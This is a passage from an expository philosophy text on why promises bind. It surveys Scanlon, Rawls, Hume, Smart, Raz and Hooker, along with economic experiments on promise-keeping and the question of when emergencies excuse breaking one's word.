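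Scanlon objected that this picks out the wrong victim. In a passage Thomsen quotes, Scanlon wrote that "the obligation to keep a promise is owed to a specific individual". If the man's offence were free-riding, he would wrong everyone who keeps promises, and the neighbour would have no more reason to complain than anyone else.

*Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity* (2014) uses two cases to isolate the problem. In the first, a man promises a friend that he will drive her to the store tomorrow. In the second, he promises the friend's sister that he will drive the friend. He has to do the same thing in both cases, but if he fails, he wrongs the friend in the first and the sister in the second. The principle of fairness cannot account for this difference.

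The philosophers Margaret Gilbert and Stephen Darwall have made the same complaint against Scanlon. They argue that Principle F specifies what the promisor must do but does not explain why the promisee has any standing to demand it. Van Roojen thinks Scanlon can answer this more easily than Rawls can, because Principle F concerns only two people's interests, and a promisor who breaks his word has presumably served his own interest and ignored the promisee's.

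A practice theorist can also improve on Rawls. *Promises, Practices, and Reciprocity* develops H. L. A. Hart's idea that people who restrict their own freedom by following shared rules acquire a right that others do the same. Anyone who takes part in promising both benefits from the practice and contributes to it. Her contribution gives her a claim to whatever the rules assign her, including the performance of promises made to her. This account gets the sister's case right. It has more trouble with a promisee who has never kept a promise. He has contributed nothing to the practice, yet most people would say that a promise to him still binds.

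### The circularity objection

On Scanlon's account, a man who promises a lift does more than announce a plan. He lets his neighbour see that he knows it would be wrong to fail her once she is counting on him, and this is supposed to make her sure of him. Kolodny and Wallace (2003), in *Promises and Practices Revisited*, argued that it cannot. Applied to the lift, the argument that van Roojen quotes from them goes like this:

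1. The neighbour is to become sure of the lift because Principle F requires the man to drive her. So Principle F must already require it.
2. Principle F requires it only if he has led her to expect the lift.
3. He has led her to expect the lift only if she is already sure that he will drive her.
4. So before Principle F can make her sure, something else must have made her sure.

Scanlon had prepared a reply to an earlier version of this objection, from Elizabeth Anscombe. As Thomsen explains it, the reply relies on a different wrong, that of trying to convince someone of an intention one does not have. A speaker can commit this wrong whether or not the listener believes him. If the neighbour thinks that the man takes this wrong seriously, she can infer that he does intend to drive her. She therefore expects the lift, and Principle F applies.

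Critics have found this reply too weak, because an honest intention can change. Thomsen illustrates Michael Pratt's version of this objection with an example in which Tyler tells Jenny that he fully intends to drive her home tomorrow but is not entirely committed, because he may have to leave work early. Jenny can be certain that he now intends to drive her without being at all certain that he will. Pratt concluded that she also needs to believe that Tyler thinks he owes it to her to stick to his plan, and that only a practice of promising could give her a reason to believe this.

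Kolodny and Wallace use Hume's example of a farmer who may sincerely intend today to return his neighbour's help. That intention is poor evidence of what he will do once his own corn is in. People most want promises in this kind of situation, so an account of promising should work there.

### The hybrid account and its origins problem

Kolodny and Wallace use the practice of promising to explain the missing confidence. People have a general duty to do their part in upholding just and beneficial practices. Because the man has used the recognised form of words, this duty gives his neighbour a reason to expect the lift before Principle F applies. Once she expects it, Principle F gives him a further duty to her in particular, so she can be even more confident that he will give it.

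On this hybrid account, a man who fails to turn up commits two wrongs. He exploits a practice that other people maintain, and he lets his neighbour down. The account keeps Scanlon's point about who the victim is but drops his claim that the duty needs no practice.

Van Roojen asks how a practice of promising could have begun. The earliest promisors had no practice to uphold, so they had no practice-based duty to keep their word. They must have wrongly believed that they had one, and enough of them must have acted on that belief for a practice to develop. This is little problem for Hume, who thought that people first kept promises out of self-interest. It is more serious for Kolodny and Wallace, who hold that promisors signal that they recognise a moral obligation, because self-interested early promisors would have had no such obligation to recognise.

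### Ways out of the circle

Van Roojen also defends Scanlon directly, arguing that Principle F does not require the neighbour's confidence to come before the man's duty, since both could arise together. He thinks the real worry is that she seems to believe she will get the lift because that belief would suit her, which looks like wishful thinking.

He answers with a story from before mobile phones were common. He was driving a removal truck from his parents' house in Illinois to Nebraska, with Jennifer following in a car, when they lost each other. Each worked out that the other would ring his parents, and they rang about five minutes apart. Each call made sense only if the other was going to ring too, yet both were reasonable. The economist Thomas Schelling had asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if neither could contact the other, and most chose Grand Central Station.

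A promisor and a promisee have an easier task because they can talk. The man says he intends to drive his neighbour, and since people are expected to tell the truth, she has some reason to believe him. Van Roojen thinks that Principle F covers partial expectations as well as complete ones, so the man now has some duty to drive her. That gives her a stronger reason to expect the lift, which strengthens his duty. Both can foresee that she will end up fully expecting the lift and he will be fully obliged to give it, so they can reach that point without working through each step.

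The defence shows that the neighbour's confidence can be reasonable, but the same reasoning can also support distrust. If she starts out suspicious and the man knows it, he has a weaker duty under Principle F, which gives her less reason to trust him. Promises like Albert's to Berta therefore remain a problem. Encarnacion agrees that the circularity charge fails against Scanlon, but proposes a modified account, partly to accommodate people whom nobody believes.

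Roth (2016) argues in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation* that for a promisee to accept a promise is partly to intend that the promisor will do the thing, and to tell him so. This explains why an eavesdropper who is quite sure the promisor will perform has not accepted anything and cannot release him. It also explains why a person cannot reasonably accept two promises that conflict. Suppose one colleague promises to meet the promisee for lunch, and another promises her a report by three, which he can finish only if the first colleague skips lunch to help. She cannot consistently intend both, so she has to turn one down.

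Roth combines this with Cognitivism, the theory that anyone who intends something also believes it will happen. Someone who decides this morning to swim in the afternoon thereby comes to expect that she will swim, without first looking for evidence that she will. Similarly, the neighbour would come to expect the lift by accepting it, which would meet the requirement in step 4. But then Berta, who accepts Albert's promise while doubting that he will keep it, would also have to believe that he will keep it.

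### A society without promises?

Fieldwork may not settle whether the duty needs a practice, because theories disagree about what its findings imply. Korn and Korn (1983), in *Where People Don't Promise*, argued that the Kingdom of Tonga has no social institution of promising. If they are right, practice theories imply that Tongans have no duty to keep promises to one another. Scanlon's theory implies that a Tongan who deliberately assures a friend of something can still have such a duty.

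But Korn and Korn also grant that Tongans swear oaths to one another and make and uphold legal contracts. A practice theorist can treat the oaths as promising under another name, and Scanlon can treat them as a way of giving assurance.

Even a society with no oaths or contracts would not settle whether the duty depends on a social practice. If its members felt no duty to honour their assurances, Scanlon could say that they had overlooked one, since he asks which principles people could reasonably reject, not which ones they follow. It would be more awkward for Rawls if people with no practice of promising regularly held one another to their assurances, because they would be doing something very like what he said was impossible.

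### Why people keep promises in the laboratory

Economists have tested the related question of whether people keep promises because they would feel guilty about disappointing others or because they want to keep their word whatever others expect.

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, argued that people keep promises to avoid guilt. In their game, one player decides whether to trust a second, who can then share the money or keep all of it. The second player may send a message beforehand. Those who thought their partners expected them to share were more likely to do so, and messages increased both the sharing and the belief that partners expected it. But Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, pointed out that a promise both raises the partner's expectations and commits the speaker, so either could explain the sharing.

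Vanberg separated the two explanations by switching partners. He recruited 192 students in Jena, who each played eight rounds, with a different person every time. In each round, two players exchanged short messages, and most promised to share. The computer then chose one of them, who could either take 14 euros and leave the other with nothing, or take 10 euros and give the other a five-in-six chance of 12.

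Before the decision, the computer gave half of the deciders a new partner. These deciders knew about the switch and could read the messages their new partner had exchanged with somebody else. The partners did not know whether they had been switched, so those who had received a promise expected just as much either way.

Deciders who had promised to share and kept the same partner shared 73 percent of the time. Deciders who had made the same promise but were switched to a new partner, whom someone else had promised to share with, shared 54 percent of the time. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they thought their partners expected. When the new partner had received no promise, switched deciders thought that partner expected much less, but they still shared 52 percent of the time. Someone else's promise therefore raised what deciders thought a new partner expected but made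 little difference to how often they shared.

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) point out in *Promises and expectations* that Vanberg's switched deciders had promised nothing to their new partners, so their behaviour cannot show whether a partner's expectations matter to someone who has made that partner a promise. They therefore kept the original pairs together and varied the expectations at random. Their 280 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played a similar game in which the decider might be unable to pay. After the messages, both players learned whether the chance of being able to pay was five in six or one in six. A decider who could pay therefore had a partner who was either hopeful or expected almost nothing, although the promise was the same.

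After a promise, deciders who could pay gave an average of $7.08 out of a possible $12 to hopeful partners and $6.48 to resigned ones. The difference was not significant among deciders who had sent no message or had only chatted. Ederer and Stremitzer concluded that people mind disappointing expectations that their own promises support. Each decider chose for both situations, so some may have felt they ought to give different answers. However, Ederer and Stremitzer report that Mischkowski and colleagues (2016) found similar results using different people for each situation.

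Sixty cents is a small effect. Deciders who had promised gave about $2.16 more than those who had not, though part of that gap may arise because more generous people are more willing to promise.

Later work has supported the basic finding but complicated the explanation. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a double-blind rerun of the 2006 experiment to test whether people had kept their promises for the sake of an outside observer. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. In *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018) credited Vanberg with causal evidence for one explanation and Ederer and Stremitzer with causal evidence for the opposite one, and called the picture incomplete.

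Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Promises or Agreements?*, reported evidence that people are most inclined to keep a promise when the other person has promised something in return. Most of Vanberg's pairs had exchanged promises, so his deciders may have been honouring an agreement as well as keeping their word. Experimenters have studied another motive, an aversion to being seen as a promise-breaker (Grubiak 2025).

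### From motives to duties

Vanberg's experiment does not refute Scanlon's account, even though it seems to show that expectations do not matter, because Principle F applies only to a person who has deliberately created the expectation himself. A switched decider had given his new partner no assurance, so Scanlon would not say that he owed that partner anything under the principle. A practice theorist would agree, because the rules of promising bind only the person who promised. The experiment counts against a theory about guilt, but it is consistent with both philosophical accounts.

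The sixty-cent difference shows why people's motives cannot determine what they owe. Suppose a man has promised $12 and can pay it, but he notices that his partner has nearly given up hope and pays less. His behaviour may be common, but that doesn't mean he owed less. He may have taken advantage of her low expectations.

The findings can still test claims about what people are able to do. They suggest that promises between strangers can change behaviour even when nobody can enforce them, and any account of promising as a useful source of security needs this to be true. They also bear more directly on Hume than on Scanlon or Rawls, at least if Cohon is right that Hume bases the duty on moral feeling. But Hume was concerned with what observers disapprove of, and these experiments mostly measured what promisors did.

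### What changes for exceptions

A promisor who wants an exception has to justify it to somebody, and the two sides disagree about whom. If the son in the estate case would be free-riding, he owes the justification to everyone who keeps promises, and many of them might welcome what the money could do. Rawls would reply that the rules do not let him meet his obligation to them that way. On Scanlon's account, he owes the justification to the one person he assured, because he would be helping others, to whom he had promised nothing, at that person's expense. On the hybrid account, he owes it both to that person and to everyone who keeps promises.

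Both sides agree that the promisee has the power to release the promisor. For Scanlon, this follows from the purpose of assurance, since a person who no longer wants it can give it up. A practice theorist must say that the rules assign the power to the promisee, presumably because people would not want promises they could not cancel. On either view, benefiting from a promise does not give someone this power. If the man promised the sister that he would take her sibling to the store, the sibling can refuse to get into the car, but only the sister can release the man from his promise. Roth adds that a promise to someone already dead would be more like a vow than a real promise, because the dead cannot accept it. This does not excuse the son, because his father was alive when the promise was made and agreed to it.

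A secret breach is less serious only if breaking promises is wrong because it damages the practice. The fairness argument does not depend on such damage, since a passenger who dodges the fare travels at other people's expense even if no inspector finds out. Scanlon's argument does not depend on the promisee learning the truth, because the promisee wanted the thing to happen, not merely to believe that it would. If Harold's acquaintance tells his embarrassing story in a distant city, she has broken her assurance to him even if he never hears of it. Hiding the breach also denies him the chance to complain or ask for amends.

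## Why keep a promise when breaking it would do more good

People can break promises, and often do, but a baseball batter who has had three strikes cannot take a fourth. If he stays at the plate and keeps swinging, he is no longer batting. A man who has promised his neighbour a lift to the station on Friday can stay in bed, but he will have broken his promise.

This difference leaves a gap in Rawls's 1955 argument. He held that anyone who wants to perform an action defined by a practice has to follow its rules, as someone who wants to make a will has to find out how to make one. That is true of making a promise, but the son in the estate case has already made his and is now deciding where to send some money. The rules of promising determine what would count as keeping his word and which excuses he could give. He can accept those rules, agree that "it was best on the whole" is not a recognised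 excuse, and still ask whether to do what they require.

Rawls knew that people break the rules of practices, since he listed penalties and offences among what those rules define. Salvatore points out that people break the rules of games too, where a foul is a wrong move that a referee can punish. Rawls called his argument logical, yet he concluded that weighing the case on its merits "is not open to" the promisor. If he meant only that the promisor cannot offer the result of that weighing as a defence, the son may reply that nobody will ever ask him for one. If he meant that the promisor ought not to act on the result, he was making a moral claim that needs a moral reason.

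A chess player who walks away from the board loses only the game. The philosopher Hanfling asks whether a promisor can likewise say "I don't want to play any more" when the time comes to keep his word. A guest may tell his host that he will not be coming to tomorrow's party, but he is withdrawing one promise, not declining to take part in the institution of promising. Hanfling cites A. I. Melden, who argued against Rawls that the promisor's reason for keeping his word is the right he has given the promisee, not the rule of promising. That would explain why a promisor cannot escape the promisee's claim by losing interest in the practice. An act consequentialist, however, will ask why the promisee's right should prevail when respecting it does less good.

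### Cavell on promises and games

Stanley Cavell, an American philosopher and friend of Rawls, discussed the 1955 essay in *The Claim of Reason* (1979). He agreed that people who understand promising do not keep or break promises on general utilitarian grounds. But he doubted that promising was an institution people could adopt for its advantages, or that it worked much like a game.

In *Autonomy Here and Now*, Arviv (2010) explains the first doubt by returning to the batter. A fan could argue for allowing four strikes, and baseball would survive the change, but people who were free to back out whenever it seemed best would not be making promises at all. Rawls had written of the "obvious utilitarian advantages" of denying promisors that freedom. Cavell found these advantages too obvious, since people who could not commit themselves to anything could not have a society. He called promising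 "the precondition of any institutions among persons at all".

If Cavell is right, the son cannot sensibly ask, as a reformer, whether promising should allow the general utilitarian defence, because that reform would end promising. Smaller reforms still make sense. For example, people could agree that promises to the dying expire after ten years and go on making them. One can also ask, as Hume did, how two farmers would manage without promises, so Rawls's claim that the practice is useful makes sense.

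Cavell also denied that a promisor holds an office. Nascimento (2025), in *Regras, razões e respostas*, contrasts the promisor with a judge or a juror, who has a defined role in a trial. People learn to excuse broken promises as they learn to excuse anything else that goes wrong, and no umpire settles their disputes. According to Arviv, Cavell thought an argument about a broken promise would depend on questions like whether the speaker had seriously promised, and whether something really prevented him or he merely gave in to temptation. People might also ask whether he should have made the promise, knowing what was likely to happen, and whether he did what he could to limit the damage.

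The players of a game know before they start which moves the rules require and which are only good play. In a moral argument, people often disagree about what someone must do and what he only ought to do. For example, a man explains that he would offend a poor man only because he has to help his sister. His friend replies that he ought to help her, but not if it means offending the poor man. Cavell concluded that someone who answers a criticism by citing the rules of an institution is refusing to discuss the moral question, and must take responsibility for refusing.

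Suppose the son keeps his promise, and a doctor at a hospital that could have used the money asks him why. If he says that those are the rules of promising, he tells her nothing she didn't already know. He has to explain why he was prepared to let her patients go without that help to keep his word to his father. Cavell would not have accepted an explanation of what a promise is as an answer to the doctor's question, though he also did not think the son could excuse breaking the promise by saying that it was best on the whole.

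### Rule worship

A year after Rawls's essay, Smart (1956) asked in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* what reason anyone could have to follow a useful rule when breaking it would do more good. He was defending act consequentialism, which he called "extreme" utilitarianism, against philosophers who judged acts by rules and judged only the rules by their consequences.

Smart imagined a rule that gives the best results in 99 percent of cases. He thought a person who is in a hurry, or who may be biased, should follow it. But if someone has worked out the consequences, has good reason to trust his own impartiality, and knows that breaking the rule would have better results this time, Smart thought it "monstrous" to tell him to obey anyway. He said this would make an idol of the rule, and called it "superstitious rule-worship".

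Smart compared following the rule to keep promises to steering by an almanac that gives a ship's correct position 99 percent of the time. Sailors should use the almanac if they have no time for the full calculation or often make mistakes in it. But they would be fools to steer by it if they had done the calculation and were sure of the answer.

Smart's example of a promise closely resembles the estate case. On a desert island, a man promises a dying friend that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he realises a hospital would do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise. Smart conceded that breaking it would slightly weaken the man's habit of keeping his word, and that the man would have to lie whenever anyone asked what his friend had wanted. Smart was "pretty sure" he would keep the promise himself, but he thought the man ought to give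 the money to the hospital. He also thought it would be rational to condemn the man if somebody later found a note in a bottle that revealed the truth, because condemning promise-breakers does good even when a particular breach was right.

The almanac is a poor model of promising as Rawls understood it, because on the practice conception the rule that people keep their promises is not an estimate of which act would be best. But Smart's question does not depend on the almanac. He understood how having the best results could be a reason for an act, but not why belonging to a class of acts that usually have good results should be one. He would hardly have found it a better reason that a practice requires the act.

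Some rules do seem to give people reasons. British drivers keep left because that is the rule, though keeping right would work just as well. Smart answered that the rule only helps drivers predict what others will do. In a country of "super-anarchists", who always do the opposite of what they are told, a driver who knew the rule was to keep left should keep right, because everyone else would.

This account works for traffic but not for promises. A driver who expects everyone else to keep left has a reason to keep left himself. In Hume's story, the neighbour whose corn is already in gains nothing by predicting what the other farmer will do. The other farmer is the one who needs a prediction, and the neighbour's promise helps him make it only if the neighbour treats the promise as a reason to turn up.

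Smart's discussion of driving also gives Rawls some support. Smart imagined four benevolent drivers, each with a train to catch, approaching a crossroads at the same moment in a country without traffic rules. It would be best for one to go and three to stop, but no driver can be sure that the others will stop, so all four do. Smart then supposed that drivers have a habit of stopping, which each follows with probability *p*. If a driver would gain *m* points by going, and each driver would lose *n* points in a crash, it is rational for him to go only when *m* > 3*n*(1 − *p*). If *n* is a thousand times *m*, *p* has to be above about 99.97 percent, so the drivers will normally keep waiting. A public rule about who goes first would let them all get moving. Rawls had given this kind of confusion as a reason for having practices.

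### Rules with every good exception

Smart's last objection was that rule consequentialism would become act consequentialism if its rules included "do whatever has the best results." Stephen Toulmin, one of Smart's opponents, allowed people to decide a case on its merits when two rules conflict. The new rule would conflict with "keep your promises" whenever breaking a promise did more good, so people would decide all those cases on their merits.

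The American philosopher David Lyons gave a more general argument of this kind in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965). In the desert-island case, following the rule "keep your promises" deprives the hospital of a fortune. We could amend the rule to "keep your promises, except a secret promise to a dead friend whose money would do more good elsewhere". The two rules differ only in cases where a breach does more good, so it seems better for people to follow the amended one. Other cases like this will justify further amendments. Once no amendment can improve the rule, it permits a breach wherever a breach would do more good, and it requires the same acts as act consequentialism.

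This argument assumes that an amendment changes only what promisors do. But the rules of a practice are public, so the people who accept promises also know about the amendment. Rawls argued that in the estate case, a public exception of this kind would leave fathers unable to get the promise they wanted.

Suppose that each of a hundred fathers gains 2 units of good from being able to count on a deathbed promise, and that in ten of the families the money would later do 10 units more good elsewhere. If those ten sons break their promises and no father suspected that they might, the breaches add 100 units and the fathers lose nothing. If everybody knows that sons do this, no father can be sure that his own son will keep his promise. The fathers then lose up to 200 units in total, twice what the breaches add. With other numbers the exception might be worth having, and a rule consequentialist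 should then accept it. But the good that each breach does is not enough to show that the exception would improve the rule.

Salvatore uses traffic lights to make the same point. Stopping at a red light sometimes does more harm than good. But if everybody knew that drivers would stop only when they thought it best, nobody could rely on the light, and there would be no point in installing it.

A rule that listed every useful exception would also be too long to teach, and someone who wanted an excuse to break a promise could probably find one in it. So the best public rule will have fairly few exceptions and will forbid some breaches that would do good. Scanlon's appeal to security avoided the collapse in a similar way.

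But this answer to Lyons makes it harder for rule consequentialists to answer Smart. On their view, the best rule does not permit every beneficial breach, so the son may have to keep his promise when breaking it would do more good. The rule may be the best one for everyone to know, but that does not help the son, since nobody will know that he broke it.

### Fairness to other promise-keepers

By the time he wrote *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls had separated the rule that defines promising from the moral duty to follow it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his rule of promising is that someone who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances is to do X, unless certain excusing conditions apply. This rule only defines a move in a practice, like a rule of baseball. A promise made under it is *bona fide* if the practice is just. Rawls's principle of fidelity then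 requires people to keep *bona fide* promises. He based it on the principle of fairness, which bans free-riding.

Michael Thompson thinks Rawls assumed in 1955 that a justified practice automatically justifies the actions it requires, though Salvatore denies this. Either way, the principle of fairness provides a moral reason that the comparison with baseball could not.

One of Smart's examples tests this reason well. During hot weather, the authorities forbid people to water their gardens. One man expects that nearly everybody will obey and that the little water he uses will make no difference. He secretly waters some flowers in a secluded corner and sends them anonymously to a home for old ladies. Smart asked his readers whether they were still so sure that the man had done wrong. Readers who accept the principle of fairness can still be sure. The man's neighbours gave up their flowers to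 save water, and he took advantage of that without giving up his own. He grew the flowers for the old ladies, but his neighbours might have liked to give flowers away too.

The son is in a similar position. His father could trust him partly because other people keep such promises, including people who could have found better uses for the money. But the principle applies only to those who have accepted the benefits of a practice or used it to further their own interests. If the son promised out of pure kindness and gained nothing, it is odd to call him a free-rider. Rawls could reply that the son wanted to comfort his father and used the practice of promising to do it.

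The principle of fairness also applies only to just practices, and Rawls noted that nobody can judge whether promising is just without a proper statement of which excuses it allows. Salvatore imagines an unjust practice that holds a debtor to his promise to repay even when he needs the money to save his dying baby. Thompson objected that people who lived under this practice would then be free to break all their promises, including those that any decent practice would uphold. Salvatore replies that they would still have personal obligations, perhaps including a duty to keep some promises to avoid making matters worse. This reply is sensible, but it means the principle does not explain every duty to keep a promise.

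An act consequentialist cannot accept the principle as Rawls meant it. Rawls defended it as one that people would choose in the original position, an imagined fair situation, and not as a way to produce the most good. A consequentialist could count unfairness as bad in itself, but would then have to treat someone unfairly whenever that prevented two equally unfair acts by other people. A rule consequentialist could support a public rule against free-riding because of its good results, but would be no better able than before to tell the son why he should follow it in secret. The principle gives the son a reason, but only if he accepts that he can owe something to other promise-keepers even when fulfilling that obligation does less good.

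### Reasons that do not count

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that a promise gives the promisor both an ordinary reason to do what he promised and an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain considerations that favour doing something else. This fits Rawls's remark that promisors give up their right to act on utilitarian considerations.

An exclusionary reason can lead to a different decision than a very heavy ordinary reason. Suppose first that the son's promise is an ordinary reason with a weight of 100, and that each stranger who benefited from redirecting the money would gain 3 units. If ten strangers would benefit, the total gain is 30 and he should keep his promise. If forty would benefit, the total is 120 and he should break it, although none of them would gain much.

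Suppose instead that the promise has an ordinary weight of only 20 but excludes small benefits to strangers. The son ignores the forty gains and keeps his promise, as he would if there were sixty or a hundred. Then he learns that one person will suffer a terrible harm, of 90 units, unless he uses the money to prevent it. If the promise does not exclude such harms, he compares 90 with 20 and breaks the promise. On the first account, he would have compared 90 with 100 and let the person suffer.

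No single weight gives the second set of answers, because it would have to be more than 120 to outweigh the forty small gains and less than 90 to be outweighed by the terrible harm. Someone who prefers weights could avoid this by refusing, as Scanlon does, to add up small benefits to different people, but a consequentialist who judges outcomes by their total good has to add them.

It is hard to say which considerations a promise excludes. If four million strangers would each gain 3 units, it seems fanatical for the son to ignore them. But if a large enough number can defeat the exclusion, he has to keep track of the total. A defender of Raz can reply that noticing an enormous gain is different from constantly checking for a slightly better use, just as one can see that a house is on fire without appraising the furniture. The boundary will still be vague, as it is for Ross and Scanlon.

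The son may also ask how a promise could exclude anything. Raz, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explained that people have "normative powers", which are abilities to change their own or others' duties by acting with that aim. He said people have these powers because having them is valuable. He compared promises to decisions, which open some options by closing others. A person who could never commit himself to others would miss forms of cooperation and friendship that depend on trust.

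Raz used the benefits of promising to explain why people have the power to bind themselves, so his explanation may sound consequentialist. But in his view, once people have used that power, they are bound even when keeping the promise does less good. Smart would have objected to that step, just as he objected to following a useful rule when breaking it would be better.

An act consequentialist can accept the exclusion only as a mental habit. A promisor who knows he tends to exaggerate the benefits of breaking a promise may do best to ignore small benefits, which is close to Hare's advice. But such a habit only guards against mistakes, whereas Raz thought a valid exclusionary reason applies even to someone who is right about the reasons it excludes.

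### The lawyer and the secret will

Christine Korsgaard argued in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that a person who understood Hume's theory might stop trusting her own sense of duty. In her example, which Dannenberg quotes, a lawyer finds a dead client's will that nobody else knows about. It leaves his fortune to a worthless nephew and replaces an earlier will that left the money to valuable medical research. The lawyer would disapprove of herself if she destroyed the new will. But she has read Hume, and believes she disapproves of unjust acts because such acts tend to undermine the system of justice. Destroying this will would not undermine anything, and it would help medical research.

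Korsgaard thought the lawyer would therefore conclude that her disapproval was poorly grounded. It might still be strong enough to stop her from destroying the will, but she would get rid of it if she could. Korsgaard called this a "normative failure". The lawyer has promised nothing to the nephew, but the son in the estate case could reason the same way about his reluctance to betray his father.

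Dannenberg replies that the lawyer has misunderstood what she values. She can admire people who follow the rules of property because leaving certain decisions to the rules makes them trustworthy even when everyone is competing for scarce resources, rather than because the rules are shortcuts to good results. On Dannenberg's reading, Hume's story about the origin of promises works in a similar way. It helps people who already care about keeping their word to see what the practice is for, which usually makes them care more, but it would not convince a sceptic that he ought to keep his.

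This reply does not remove the lawyer's conflict, and Dannenberg does not want it to. The lawyer knows she is obliged to disclose the will. She must decide whether to violate that obligation for the sake of people who may die without the research, and no higher principle settles the question. Dannenberg would probably disclose the will but would not expect the families of those who died to accept the decision, and might have no defence that would satisfy them.

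Dannenberg would have little respect for a lawyer who destroyed the will because she thought the rules were obviously outweighed. A lawyer who began to doubt the institution itself would deserve more respect. She might ask whether a system of property is worth upholding if it lets one person control a fortune on which countless lives depend. Rawls left open what a promisor should do if he came to think the rules of promising were bad. Dannenberg accepts that such doubts can weaken people's sense of obligation and lead them to break the rules. The son might likewise come to believe that the dead should have no say over money that living people need. But he would have to apply that belief to all such promises, including any he hopes his own children will make to him.

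The reply is more effective against Korsgaard than against Smart. If the lawyer wants to be someone others can rely on, she has a reason not to make an exception whenever she sees a good case for one, and she keeps that reason even when she understands Hume's theory. Smart, though, distrusted "artificially begotten" attachments to rules and thought that no feeling was a better guide than benevolence. Dannenberg does not try to prove him wrong. The defence relies on Hume's account of how feelings move people, and Dannenberg notes that the charge of rule worship may still succeed against rule utilitarians. The defence also gives the son less than Rawls wanted, because he has a real obligation to his father but might decide to violate it.

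A consequentialist might try to adopt the lawyer's devotion without the rest of Hume's theory. *Motive Utilitarianism* (Adams, 1976) discusses a theory that judges motives by their utility, as other forms of utilitarianism judge acts or practices. People devoted to keeping their word may do more good over a lifetime than people who are always ready to reconsider. If so, devotion is the better motive, even though it will sometimes lead them to do less good than they could.

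An act consequentialist can agree with this and raise his children accordingly, but he will not conclude that every act done from the best motive is right. Smart imagined a man who jumps in to save someone drowning near Berchtesgaden in 1938 and turns out to have rescued Hitler. Smart thought the rescue was wrong but that we should praise the rescuer, because courage and kindness like his usually do good. Similarly, he could have praised the lawyer for disclosing the will while believing that she should have burned it.

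## Which emergencies release a person from a promise

A woman driving to a promised lunch comes upon a cyclist lying injured in the road. Hardly any philosopher would tell her to drive on. But Hume, Rawls and Scanlon cannot justify stopping merely on the ground that helping the cyclist does more good than keeping the promise. They need a reason that would not also let the son redirect his father's money.

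They need an exception already built into the understood terms of promising. All three accounts can include one, though in different words.

### How the three accounts word it

Rawls allowed a promisor to plead that "the consequences of keeping one's promise would have been extremely severe". He thought utilitarians would want every practice to include this defence, since any set of rules has to rely on people's good sense and make some concession to hard cases. He also allowed a looser exception. People expect a practice to operate in certain circumstances, which nobody could describe completely, and if those circumstances change, a promisor may be free of his obligation even though no rule mentions the case. For example, if a man promises to mind a neighbour's shop on Monday and the army evacuates the town on Sunday, nobody would expect him to go back and open the shop.

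Rawls warned readers not to confuse such defences with a "general option to weigh each particular case". Pleading severe consequences can look like this kind of weighing because it also appeals to consequences. But a promisor who makes that plea has to show that keeping his word would have led to something terrible, not just that breaking it would have produced a better total. This distinction is harder to draw when keeping a promise does no damage but gives up a large benefit. If the son's money could have built a new hospital wing, one might call the lack of a wing an extremely severe consequence of keeping his promise. But counting every large missed benefit in this way would bring back the general utilitarian defence. Rawls said only that there were too many complexities to go into the details.

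Scanlon's Principle F allows for emergencies with the phrase "special justification". A promisee can release the promisor for any reason, but a special justification does not need her agreement, so it has to rest on a principle that neither she nor anyone else who relies on promises could reasonably reject. The phrase does not specify how serious the justification must be, but a slightly better use of one's time could hardly count as special, since one is available on most days.

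Hume's *Of Passive Obedience* concerns subjects' duty to obey their rulers, but it begins with justice in general. Hume rejected the maxim that people should do justice "though the universe be destroyed", because the rules of justice exist for the sake of society, and keeping them while society perishes sacrifices the end to the means. His examples are a governor who burns a town's suburbs because they help the enemy to approach, and a general who plunders a neutral country because he cannot otherwise feed his army. Hume did not mention promises here, but he had explained them, like property, as a convention that serves society, so the same reasoning should apply to them.

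The example of the general is uncomfortable, because the neutral country has done nothing wrong and a plundering army can usually say that it had no choice. Hume recognized the temptation to plead necessity. He sided with those who "draw the bond of allegiance very close" and allow rebellion only as a last resort. He also asked what people would think of a preacher who made it his chief study to find cases of necessity, when we are already "but too much inclined, of ourselves, to embrace and to extend" such exceptions. Still, he accepted that there was reason to insist on exceptions to the duty of obedience, because opponents had denied that there were any and because the British constitution left resistance as the only remedy against a king who usurped power.

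Hume's emergencies threaten a whole town or state, so they do not obviously cover one injured cyclist. An earlier passage, in *Of the measures of allegiance*, fits her case better. Hume observed there that people seldom make an exception to a general rule "unless that exception have the qualities of a general rule" and rests on many common cases. He thought resistance to tyrants qualified because rulers so often abuse their power. Stopping for a road accident also qualifies, since everybody knows that accidents happen and that people stop for them. This is close to Rawls's view that an exception to a practice further specifies its rule.

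### A rule for disasters

The philosopher Brad Hooker's version of rule consequentialism allows exceptions for emergencies. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, he judges acts by the code of rules that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone in each new generation absorbed it, with some priority for the worst off. Critics had objected that such a theory would require people to follow the rules even when this led to disaster. Hooker answered that the best code would include a rule to break the other rules when necessary to prevent disaster. For example, someone may take Hooker's car without permission if that is the only way to reach a nuclear power plant in time to avert a catastrophe.

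How bad a disaster must be to justify breaking a rule depends on the rule. Hooker, quoted in Woodard's *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists* (2022), wrote that a small disaster can justify breaking a small promise, but it takes a larger one to justify stealing, and a much larger one still to justify seriously injuring an innocent person. In *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, Woollard (2022) shows why a single standard would not work. If one death never counted as a disaster, it would be wrong to break a promise to save a life, but if it always did, it would be permissible to cut off one person's legs to save another's life.

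Hooker denied that the rule would let people break promises whenever this did a little more good. He argued that if two outcomes differ only slightly, either both are disasters or neither is. *Rule consequentialism and disasters* (Kahn 2013) gives the example of a demon who will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John lies to Harriet. John should obviously lie, and he should still lie if the demon threatens one person fewer. But if Hooker's claim is taken literally, removing one victim can never turn a disaster into something less, so after eight million steps the torture of nobody would be a disaster too. At some point, removing one victim must change whether the outcome is a disaster. Richard Arneson asked why, if it is wrong to follow the rules when the result is a disaster, it should be right to follow them when the result is a near disaster.

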